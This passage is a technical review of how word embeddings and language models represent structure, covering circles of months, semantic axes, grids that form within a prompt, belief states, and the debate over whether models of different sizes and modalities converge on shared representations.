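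An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. A model like word2vec learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one for each dimension it has. The coordinate of word *i* in dimension μ is

$$w_{i\mu}=\phi_\mu(i)\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

where φ is the eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue.

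Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. Write *c*(*d*) for the entry of two months that are *d* months apart, counting round the year. Take a wave that completes one cycle a year, with the value cos(2π*j*/12) for month *j*, and multiply it by the months' part of the table. The result for month *i* is

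$$\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi(i+d)}{12}=\Big[\sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

The two sides are equal because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and the sine terms cancel, since *c* is the same for three months later and three months earlier. The wave therefore keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector. For the same reason, a sine wave is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The two waves give month *i* the coordinates cos(2π*i*/12) and sin(2π*i*/12) at the same scale, which place it on a circle.

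This argument treats the months as if they were the whole vocabulary, which is valid when the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly.

### Ripples, timelines and maps

Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are eigenvectors too, so the months have further coordinates. On Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as months get further apart. With many points evenly spaced round the loop, the amplitude of the wave with *n* cycles is then

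$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ is the distance over which the exponential falls by a factor of about 2.7, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. For σ = 1, the first three amplitudes are:

| Cycles per year | Amplitude | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(2/10.9) = 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 | √(2/40.5) = 0.22 | 16% |
| 3 | √(2/89.8) = 0.15 | 7% |

The months form roughly a circle, which the faster waves bend slightly into ripples. In three dimensions, the months lie on a saddle-shaped surface because the third coordinate rises and falls twice a year.

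The symmetry guarantees waves, but the circle dominates only if co-occurrence falls slowly. If σ were 0.1, the second wave would be 89 per cent as large as the first, and the circle would be just one of several patterns of similar size.

Years don't wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. Plotting any two of its coordinates against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two oscillations trace on an oscilloscope.

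The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and locations so easily. A probe for position has to approximate a straight line with a sum of waves. If the position runs from −1 to 1, the best single sine wave leaves 39 per cent of the variance unexplained, the first three leave 17 per cent, and the first ten leave about 6 per cent. The representation's strongest coordinates hold the slowest waves, so a probe needs only a few of them to reach a high R². We would therefore expect word-pair counts alone to make places and dates easy to decode linearly.

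### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings for 25,000 words, derived from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The months and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted shapes. The theory correctly predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually missed their overall scale, because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table does. The curve for years also had small kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence doesn't depend only on distance in time.

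To test a language model, they gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took the hidden state at the last token. The same circle and open curve appeared. One of two departures from the theory was that 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar hidden states, because Gemma reads years digit by digit.

The other departure was *May*, which the verb *may* pulls out of place in the word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they calculated the circle's axes. Gemma had the same distortion when given only the month's name, but with the full prompt, *May* moved towards its proper place as it passed through the layers. A static embedding has a single vector for both meanings, so it can't adjust to context in this way. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the researchers had converted the whole corpus to lower case, which removed a clue that helps distinguish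 the month from the verb.

They also predicted the main patterns for the 48 contiguous American states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states' centres. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma all showed similar gradual changes across the map. This test is looser than the others. The researchers chose the theory's two parameters by eye, and they omitted Gemma's strongest pattern because it only separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

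Word embeddings learn only from word-pair counts and have the same circle as Gemma, so those counts are enough to explain Gemma's circle. They haven't been proven to cause it, because nobody has retrained Gemma on altered text.

### A circle without pairs of months

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues removed the counts that seem to create the circle. They set the table's entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. Their abstract mentions removing all sentences that contain two months, but this experiment edited the table and left the other counts from those sentences in place. If the vectors could reproduce the table exactly, the circle would vanish. But they had only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order.

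The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. *Ski* appears more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects which words a text contains:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

Here *t* is the time of year, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the season when word *i* is most common, and *g* is largest at zero and decreases on both sides. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year makes the PMI of two words depend only on the gap between their seasons. The symmetry now applies to every seasonal word and produces the same waves.

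The eigenvalues of these waves grow with the number of seasonal words. The pairs of months fill only 144 of the table's 625 million cells, so changing them hardly affects the strongest eigenvectors. A model with a limited number of dimensions fills in the months' relations from the pattern in the rest of the table. Karkada and colleagues tested this by building a tiny table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the months' order. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*.

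Co-occurrence statistics can therefore encode a relation between two words that never appear together. Anyone who explains a pattern in hidden states by "mere co-occurrence" is granting that static embeddings can capture quite a lot of structure.

### Soft, kind and beautiful

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel. The ratings are so correlated that three dimensions capture most of their variation, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure in the middle layers of two Llama models. For each of 32 scales, they averaged the difference in hidden states across ten pairs of antonyms to get a semantic axis, then measured where 360 words fell along it.

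The words' positions along the axes correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and just over 0.8. The axes also overlapped in the way human ratings do. Three dimensions accounted for over 45 per cent of the variance among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. If the axes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 9 per cent. Pushing a word along one axis also shifted the model's ratings of it on other axes, and the shift was larger for axes that pointed in similar directions.

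Much of this structure exists before any layer has run. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) applied a similar method to the token embeddings of Gemma 3 models and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings. The two studies used different models and word lists, so the difference between their correlations doesn't measure what the layers add. Semantic axes are among the clearest cases of continuity with earlier work. The method comes from research on word embeddings, where researchers had already found that axes such as masculine–feminine and rich–poor overlap in meaningful ways.

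### Grids formed within a prompt

The shapes so far are arrangements of words that persist across prompts. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues looked for an arrangement that exists only in one prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird* and *sand*, on a 4-by-4 grid and took a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. They then averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions with the most variance.

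After enough steps, the plot showed a recognisable grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, *apple* and *orange* were close together in layer 6, as expected of two fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

Fixed vectors can't do this, because they put *apple* and *bird* the same distance apart in every prompt. As with the structural probe for grammar, this is a provable difference in kind for any readout that only compares the two words' vectors, but it doesn't show how much the model had to learn.

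To track the grid as it formed, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E=\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

The energy is low when words that are neighbours on the grid have similar hidden states. It fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next step began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues proved that if a set of vectors minimises this energy without collapsing to a point or a line, the set's main directions are the waves that vary most slowly across the grid.

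These are closely related to the waves in word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model may count co-occurrences within the prompt and do something like factorising the resulting table. If so, a small word2vec model trained on the prompt alone should produce much the same grid. The only new part would be that the model forms this shape while reading.

An even simpler process might be enough. If a layer adds a little of the previous word's vector to each word's vector, words that often follow each other become more alike and the energy falls, without the model representing a grid. A good static baseline would be to apply this mixing to fixed vectors and measure how much of the grid appears.

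Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tested a related explanation, that models only copy transitions from the prompt. They mixed walks from two graphs and found both graphs in the hidden states at once, in separate sets of directions. They consider this hard to explain by copying alone and conclude that the model infers structure and copies transitions in parallel.

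Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary causal intervention. They moved a word's hidden state to another word's position along the two main directions, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the intervention. On the square grid, the figures were 57 and 17 per cent. The two plotted directions therefore affect the predictions but don't fully determine them.

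### A redefined week

When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the ordinary weekly circle still occupied the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. David and Fomin stated the new order outright, telling the model that "the normal order does NOT apply", and found that the hidden states matched the new order instead of the ordinary one. They correlated the distances between days in the hidden states with the distances around each circle. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the ordinary one. When the prompt gave the days parents and children instead, the representations of the same seven days were arranged by depth in the family tree.

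The two results are compatible because Park and colleagues used the hidden states at the words themselves, while David and Fomin used the state at the end of the prompt. When David and Fomin used the state at the day's own token, they also found the ordinary order.

They then tested whether the model used the new order by replacing the hidden state of the day in the question with that of another day. Gemma always named the day after the replacement, following the stated order under the redefined calendar and the ordinary order under the normal one.

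This is good evidence that the model reads the day's identity and applies the order in the prompt, but the model could do so without a circle, by finding the day in the prompt's list and returning the next item. This would be much like the lexical route in lists of people and their favourite foods. David and Fomin acknowledge that they did not identify which geometric direction is responsible for the effect.

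Their accuracy figures seem to me to support the list. If Gemma could move round the new circle as it might move round the old one, six steps should be about as easy as one. Gemma was always right about one step in the new order, but it scored only 57 per cent on questions of one to six steps when it had to answer at once. Reasoning step by step raised this to 100 per cent. In the ordinary week, it was nearly always right at any number of steps.

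### When a model doesn't use its map

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) raise a more general doubt about whether models can use such representations. The researchers gave similar random walks to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. When a model continued the walk directly, it usually chose a valid next word. When the walk was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came before the answer, accuracy fell sharply, even though the grid in the hidden states was just as clear.

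In a second test, the models saw the walk, then examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the 4-by-4 grid, where they did relatively well, accuracy was only about 40 per cent. Some models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty learning the rule does not fully explain the low accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues call representations learned this way "largely inert".

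All these models now have stronger successors, and the result also depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and assignment of words to the grid, so the model could not copy an answer from one to the next. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. It improved even when the examples used a differently shaped graph.

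A linear probe could decode the grid about equally well whether or not the prompt included examples. But a probe trained on hidden states from prompts with examples failed on prompts without them, so the grid had moved to different directions. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that held the grid and compared the damage with the damage from erasing random directions. The extra damage was greater when the prompt included examples, which suggests that the model was relying on the grid more. But the model still relied on the grid only partly, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out words that could not be the answer.

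A picture of the hidden states would not have shown this change, because the grid looks much the same whether or not the model relies on it.

### Belief states and line lengths

Some shapes follow from what a model must track to predict well. For example, a machine might have two hidden states, A and B. It prints H 80 per cent of the time in state A and 20 per cent in state B, and otherwise prints T. After each letter, it has a 10 per cent chance of switching state. An observer who starts with no idea of the state should put the probability of A at 0.43 after seeing H then T, and at 0.57 after seeing T then H. This running estimate is called a *belief state*. With three hidden states, the belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible histories can form an intricate fractal.

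Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained on sequences from such machines represent this geometry, and that a linear map recovers it from their hidden states. An average of fixed vectors for H and T is the same for both orders, so it can't represent the belief. The shape also comes from the process that generated the text, not from any lasting relation between the letters. This makes belief states better evidence of novelty than the months, although the transformers were small and the data artificial, as with Othello-GPT.

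A shape can also be useful to a model without being new. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a language model that uses a rippled curve to track how many characters it has written on the current line, and uses this count to decide when to start a new line. No single word's vector can hold that count, but if each vector stored its word's length, adding up the vectors since the last line break would give the count exactly. Once the line width is known, a threshold on that sum determines whether the next word fits. The curve therefore contains nothing new for a readout that adds fixed vectors.

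It is uncertain which computation the model performs with the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues cite research in which models use wave-like structure for addition. One paper they cite, *Arithmetic in the wild* (2026), reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. To find the month five months after November, a model can add 5 to 11 and subtract 12 to get 4, or April, without rotating around a twelve-month circle.

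### What a shape can decide

Any arrangement of *n* points fits into *n* − 1 dimensions, so fixed vectors could store any lasting arrangement of the twelve months, just as they could store a city's coordinates. The only question is whether training on word pairs produces such shapes, and it does for months, years and semantic axes. The geometry of categories and their subcategories is less settled. Language models arrange these as the corners of regular figures. Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet explain this arrangement, but word2vec may still produce it.

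A fixed table of vectors cannot produce arrangements that change with the text, but even an untrained network's vectors change with the text. The grids that form within a prompt would be stronger evidence of novelty if simple mixing of fixed vectors could not reproduce them. Interventions so far show that models sometimes use these grids, but only partly.

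## Are models of different sizes converging on one representation?

The months form much the same circle in word embeddings and in Gemma, and researchers keep finding shared structure in networks that different teams built and trained separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they get larger and more capable, even if they learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the world behind them.

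To test this, researchers give two models the same items and calculate a *similarity score* for how alike the models' arrangements of the resulting vectors are. They can't compare the vectors entry by entry, because the vectors have different lengths and nothing makes the tenth entry of one correspond to the tenth entry of another. In an example from Huh and colleagues, a language model and an image model agree if *apple* is about as close to *orange* in the language model as a picture of an apple is to a picture of an orange in the image model.

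### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

*Neighbour overlap* depends only on which items are close together. For each item, one finds its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all *n* items:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) are the lists of neighbours of item *i* in models A and B. Suppose each model places six words along a line:

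| | cat | dog | car | bus | tea | jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1, the highest possible score.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, depends on the distances between all pairs of items. For each model, one subtracts the average vector from every item's vector and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

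$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle \bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert\bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert\bar K_B\rVert}$$

When each item has only one coordinate, this equals the squared correlation between the two rows of positions, which is 0.25 for the six words. In model B, the animals and vehicles have swapped places, which keeps every nearest neighbour the same but changes many of the longer distances.

### Pictures and captions

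Huh and colleagues' main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, then calculated neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the overlap.

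The highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and the maximum of 1 is noise or a real difference. They chose neighbour overlap after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, so their original evidence depended on the choice of score.

They also compared 78 image models with one another. Models that could solve more of 19 classification tasks had representations more similar to each other than the weaker models did. But 61 of the 78 used one of two standard network designs and differed mainly in their training data, which was often synthetic images. The comparison is therefore good evidence that competent image models resemble each other, but weak evidence about the effect of size.

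### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models might converge as they grow. Few representations work for many tasks at once, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer to choose from. A larger model can also represent more functions, which makes it more likely to find the best one. Finally, networks tend to learn simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency gets stronger with size. Their experiments measure whether similarity increases but don't separate these causes.

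They also work out what the models would converge on in an idealised world. Their learner has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs, much as word2vec does. The best dot product for a pair is its pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant, which is essentially what Levy and Goldberg found for words. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, any two pictures occur together as often as the matching sentences do. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only sentences would then arrive at the same table of PMI values.

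Huh and colleagues checked this idea with colours. They arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and the result resembled both human judgements of similarity and a language model's arrangement of colour words. But most real data doesn't fit the assumption that each event has one picture and one sentence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

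Some critics accept the similarity but reject the claim about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probability distribution behind the observations is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't show what a representation is about, because of the philosophical "disjunction problem". If a mental state occurs both when someone sees a horse and when they see a cow at dusk, its occurrences alone don't show whether it means "horse" or "horse or cow". Two models could share such a state and get the same similarity score whichever meaning it has.

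### How chance raises the scores

Even the claim that similarity grows with size needs care, because unrelated models do not score zero. If a model's *k* neighbours were picked at random from the *n* − 1 other items, the expected neighbour overlap would be *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, regardless of how many dimensions the vectors have.

CKA is different, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In a space with many dimensions, a model can give almost every item its own direction, so its table has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Two tables like this look alike even if the models have nothing in common. The chance level grows roughly as the number of dimensions *d* divided by the number of items. For random vectors that use all their dimensions equally, it is about

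$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.16 for vectors with 192 entries and 0.89 for vectors with 8,192. These widths span about the same range as those in the picture-caption experiment. Real models use their dimensions unevenly, so their chance levels are lower, but they still tend to rise with width. Gröger and colleagues also passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, and CKA again rose with width.

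Keeping only the highest-scoring layer pair raises the scores further. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 scores will usually be higher by chance than the highest of 144. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so CKA would make them look more similar even if their representations weren't.

### Shuffling the captions

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues used a method called *null calibration*. They shuffled one model's items so that each picture had a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer. They recalculated the score for every layer pair, kept the best one, and repeated this hundreds of times. The threshold τ is the value that the best shuffled score exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

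$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They repeated the picture-caption experiment with 204 pairs of models and measured how strongly each score was correlated with the ability of the language model:

| Similarity score | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
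|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard adjustment for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on every distance, as in the example of the six words.

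All 204 pairs remained above chance on both types of score after the correction, so it does not show that language models and image models have unrelated global arrangements. The growth with ability mostly disappeared, although a moderate correlation of 0.45 remained for ordinary CKA.

Their evidence that models disagree on the distances between close neighbours is less convincing. Most pairs of models scored no better than chance on a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. This version may be too narrow to detect much. If the vectors all have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' method, two items with a cosine similarity of 0.8 get about two billionths of the weight of an item compared with itself.

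### Fifteen million pictures

Another weakness of a test with 1,024 items is that an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains one car and one lorry, both models may pick the lorry as the car's neighbour because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). In a set that large, an image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make.

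The overlap between the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and the image model DINOv2 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million for *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for *k* = 1. The overlap was higher on a version of the data with a million pictures and new captions of about 500 words each, but it still fell as the set grew.

When *k* grew with the set, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent of items, the overlap was stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original experiment had measured agreement on broad categories. The link with language ability disappeared for *k* = 10 with a million items, and it returned when *k* was 1 per cent of the set.

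The trend also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues fitted lines to the models from the original study and used them to predict the overlap of more recent ones. These lines did worse than always guessing the newer models' average overlap when ability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly held with tests closer to ordinary text prediction, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. They did not scale up the image models alongside the language models, which might have limited the overlap, but they found the same levelling off with four sizes of DINOv2.

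### Spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues contrast neighbour overlap with CKA, but the two scores differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap compares only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all the items and uses exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a score that covers all the items but ignores exact distances.

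They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. A tree for *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. For the six words in the earlier example, the trees are:

- **Model A:** cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus, bus–tea, tea–jam
- **Model B:** car–bus, bus–cat, cat–dog, dog–tea, tea–jam

They share three links out of five, so the score is 0.6. In pairs of language and image models, this score stayed above chance after null calibration and generally rose with the models' capacity. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, and that models share relations between items rather than exact distances.

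To test the distances, they gave each shared link a weight that depends on its relative length in the two models, *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub>:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

(This τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold in null calibration.) As they made the tolerance smaller, the scores fell and the trend flattened. But their moderate setting, 0.01, is already very strict. At that setting, a link whose length differs by 1 per cent between the models gets 37 per cent of the full weight. At their strictest setting, 0.0001, it gets practically none. A low score under these settings therefore doesn't mean that the distances differ in any way that matters.

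### Tests of different strength

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues proposed a reconciliation in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the earlier studies disagree largely because their tests demand different amounts of agreement. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it must also pass the other. In exact form, these tests go from weak to strong:

1. Each item has the same set of neighbours in both models.
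2. Each item ranks all the others by distance in the same order.
3. All the distances in the set have the same order.
4. The distances are the same except for an overall change of scale.
5. The distances are identical.

CKA belongs at the fourth level. Representations that agree at the third level also have matching spanning trees, but matching trees don't imply matching neighbours, or vice versa. Stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA without changing any neighbours or tree links. Huh and colleagues' theory describes learners that agree at the fifth level, but their experiments test agreement at the first.

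This explains part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. With *k* fixed at 10, using a larger test set means comparing the models over shorter distances, which is a different test. Koepke and colleagues describe the fall in much the same way, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what should count as "convergence". Models that had fully converged would agree at short distances as well as long ones.

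Shi and colleagues' objection to the spanning-tree result is more serious. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. They accounted for about 88 per cent of the shared links in the language-image pairs Shi and colleagues studied, and they account for all three in the six-word example. Only the remaining links, which join separate clusters, add information about the global arrangement. The models shared more of these than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size. The score used by You and colleagues therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

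### When the correction reverses a trend

Null calibration can create a misleading trend of its own when it corrects the best score from many layers. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.44. A larger model's best CKA is 0.60, but another of its layers uses many more dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.40. The larger model's corrected score is therefore 0.33, which makes it look less similar than the small one. If the threshold had come from the layer with the best score, it might have been 0.10, and the corrected score would have been 0.56.

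Something similar happened with the first generation of LLaMA models. Correcting the maximum over layers changed the size trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of the individual models. That generation has only four sizes, so neither number is a precise estimate of a general trend. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in CKA had the same sign before and after the correction.

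Gröger and colleagues' method is still sound for checking whether the best layer pair beats chance, but using the corrected maximum to compare models of different sizes is a problem. It is therefore still unclear whether global similarity grows with size.

One of Gröger and colleagues' results doesn't fit this explanation well. Correction reduced the trend in bias-adjusted CKA from 0.65 to −0.01. But Shi and colleagues calculate that bias-adjusted CKA has an average chance level of zero in every layer, so the correction should have changed the trend very little.

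### Same order, different distances

Models might agree on neighbours but not on distances because of how they were trained. Shi and colleagues prove this for two idealised learners that learn the same relations between items but have different training objectives. With unlimited data, a squared distance *D* in one becomes

$$g(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/2t}\right)$$

in the other, where *t* is a setting in the training objective. If *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73. The larger one was four times the smaller and is now only about 2.2 times as large. The order of the distances never changes, so the learners agree on all neighbours and spanning trees, while their CKA stays below 1 however much data they get. Two learners with the same objective would agree on the distances too.

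If this carries over to real models, low CKA between a language model and an image model wouldn't necessarily mean they had learned different things. But Shi and colleagues also tested trained networks that don't meet the assumptions of their theorems, and the results contradicted several of their predictions.

### Language models compared with each other

Most of this evidence is about whether better language models become more like image models, so it only indirectly shows whether language models of different sizes resemble each other. Direct comparisons between language models give much higher similarity scores.

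Koepke and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA-3B with OpenLLaMA-13B on the same captions. For *k* = 1, the overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the set grew to a million items. The same test with two sizes of DINOv2 gave 0.35 to 0.45. The overlap between language and image models collapses as the test set grows, so this does not happen with every pair of models.

This agreement also holds across families of models. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families detailed descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes such as breeds of dog. They checked whether the models ranked the similarities between pictures within the same class in the same order. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98.

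Language and image models agreed much less about the details than about the strongest patterns in the data. On CKA, which mostly reflects the strongest patterns, they reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level image models reached with each other. On the correlation between all their distances, they reached only 51 to 58 per cent. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each model, this correlation was 0.75 for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, but it fell to 0.55 when they included all the patterns. Adding the weaker patterns hardly lowered the agreement between two language models or between two image models, so these patterns are not just noise. Longer captions increased the agreement between language and image models up to about 100 to 250 words and made little difference after that.

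Language models have an advantage in this comparison because they receive exactly the same text, learned from overlapping collections of documents, and were mostly trained to predict the next word, while an image model starts from different information. These shared conditions could explain close agreement between language models without the models having discovered the same reality.

The best-supported finding about language and image models is that they agree with each other on broad categories, and that this agreement was higher for the more capable language models in the original study. There is no comparable evidence that they are converging on fine detail. Language models agree closely with each other even on fine detail, but these comparisons do not show whether agreement increases with model size. To show that, researchers would need to compare many pairs of language models, from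 small to large, on the same test with the layers fixed in advance.

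## Does shared structure across model sizes show that nothing new appears?

Koepke and colleagues found that two sizes of OpenLLaMA agree closely even on fine detail. Results like this suggest an argument for continuity. If a large model arranges things much as a small one does, greater size makes the arrangement more accurate but adds nothing new. And if every model resembles the slightly smaller or older one before it, that continuity might extend back to word2vec.

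The last step doesn't follow. CKA, the score based on the distances between all pairs of items, is the cosine of an angle. A CKA of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees, so five such steps can add up to 90 degrees. The first and last models in a chain could therefore have a CKA of zero, even though each model is very similar to the next. Showing that hidden states resemble static embeddings requires comparing the two directly.

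### Word2vec against 23 language models

Hu and colleagues made this comparison with 23 language models from six families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into short templates, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of" followed by the word, and used CKA to compare how the models arranged the words. At matching depths, the score stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a small drop near the last layers.

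The language models agreed much less with word2vec and GloVe than with each other. A randomly chosen score between two language models would be higher than a randomly chosen score between a language model and a static embedding at least 91 per cent of the time. Agreement also fell when the researchers shuffled the words of the templates, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. The shared structure therefore depends partly on the models reading a meaningful phrase.

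Hu and colleagues' conclusion that co-occurrence statistics cannot explain the shared structure is stronger than their test supports. The language models all received the word in the same template and were trained on similar text with the same objective, while the static embeddings received only the word. Shi and colleagues proved for two idealised learners that a difference in objectives can lower CKA by itself. The comparison also did not measure how well word2vec and GloVe agree with each other. If they agree no better with each other than with Llama, their low scores may mostly reflect noise. Under the working definitions, a larger static embedding might also close some of the gap.

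A second comparison found that two models arrange the vectors of a single word, taken from 100 Wikipedia passages, similarly, again with scores mostly above 0.7. Word2vec can't be tested this way because it gives the word the same vector in every passage. Subtracting the average turns all 100 vectors into zero, so CKA is zero divided by zero. A fairer static baseline would average the fixed vectors of the words in each passage. Passages on similar topics would then have similar vectors, and that alone might produce some of the agreement.

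### How context moves a word

Hu and colleagues also measured how context shifts a word's hidden state. For each of about 1,000 words, they subtracted the hidden state in a neutral template from the hidden state in another template, such as the one about feelings. No single direction accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in these shifts. Concrete words shifted in more uniform directions than abstract ones.

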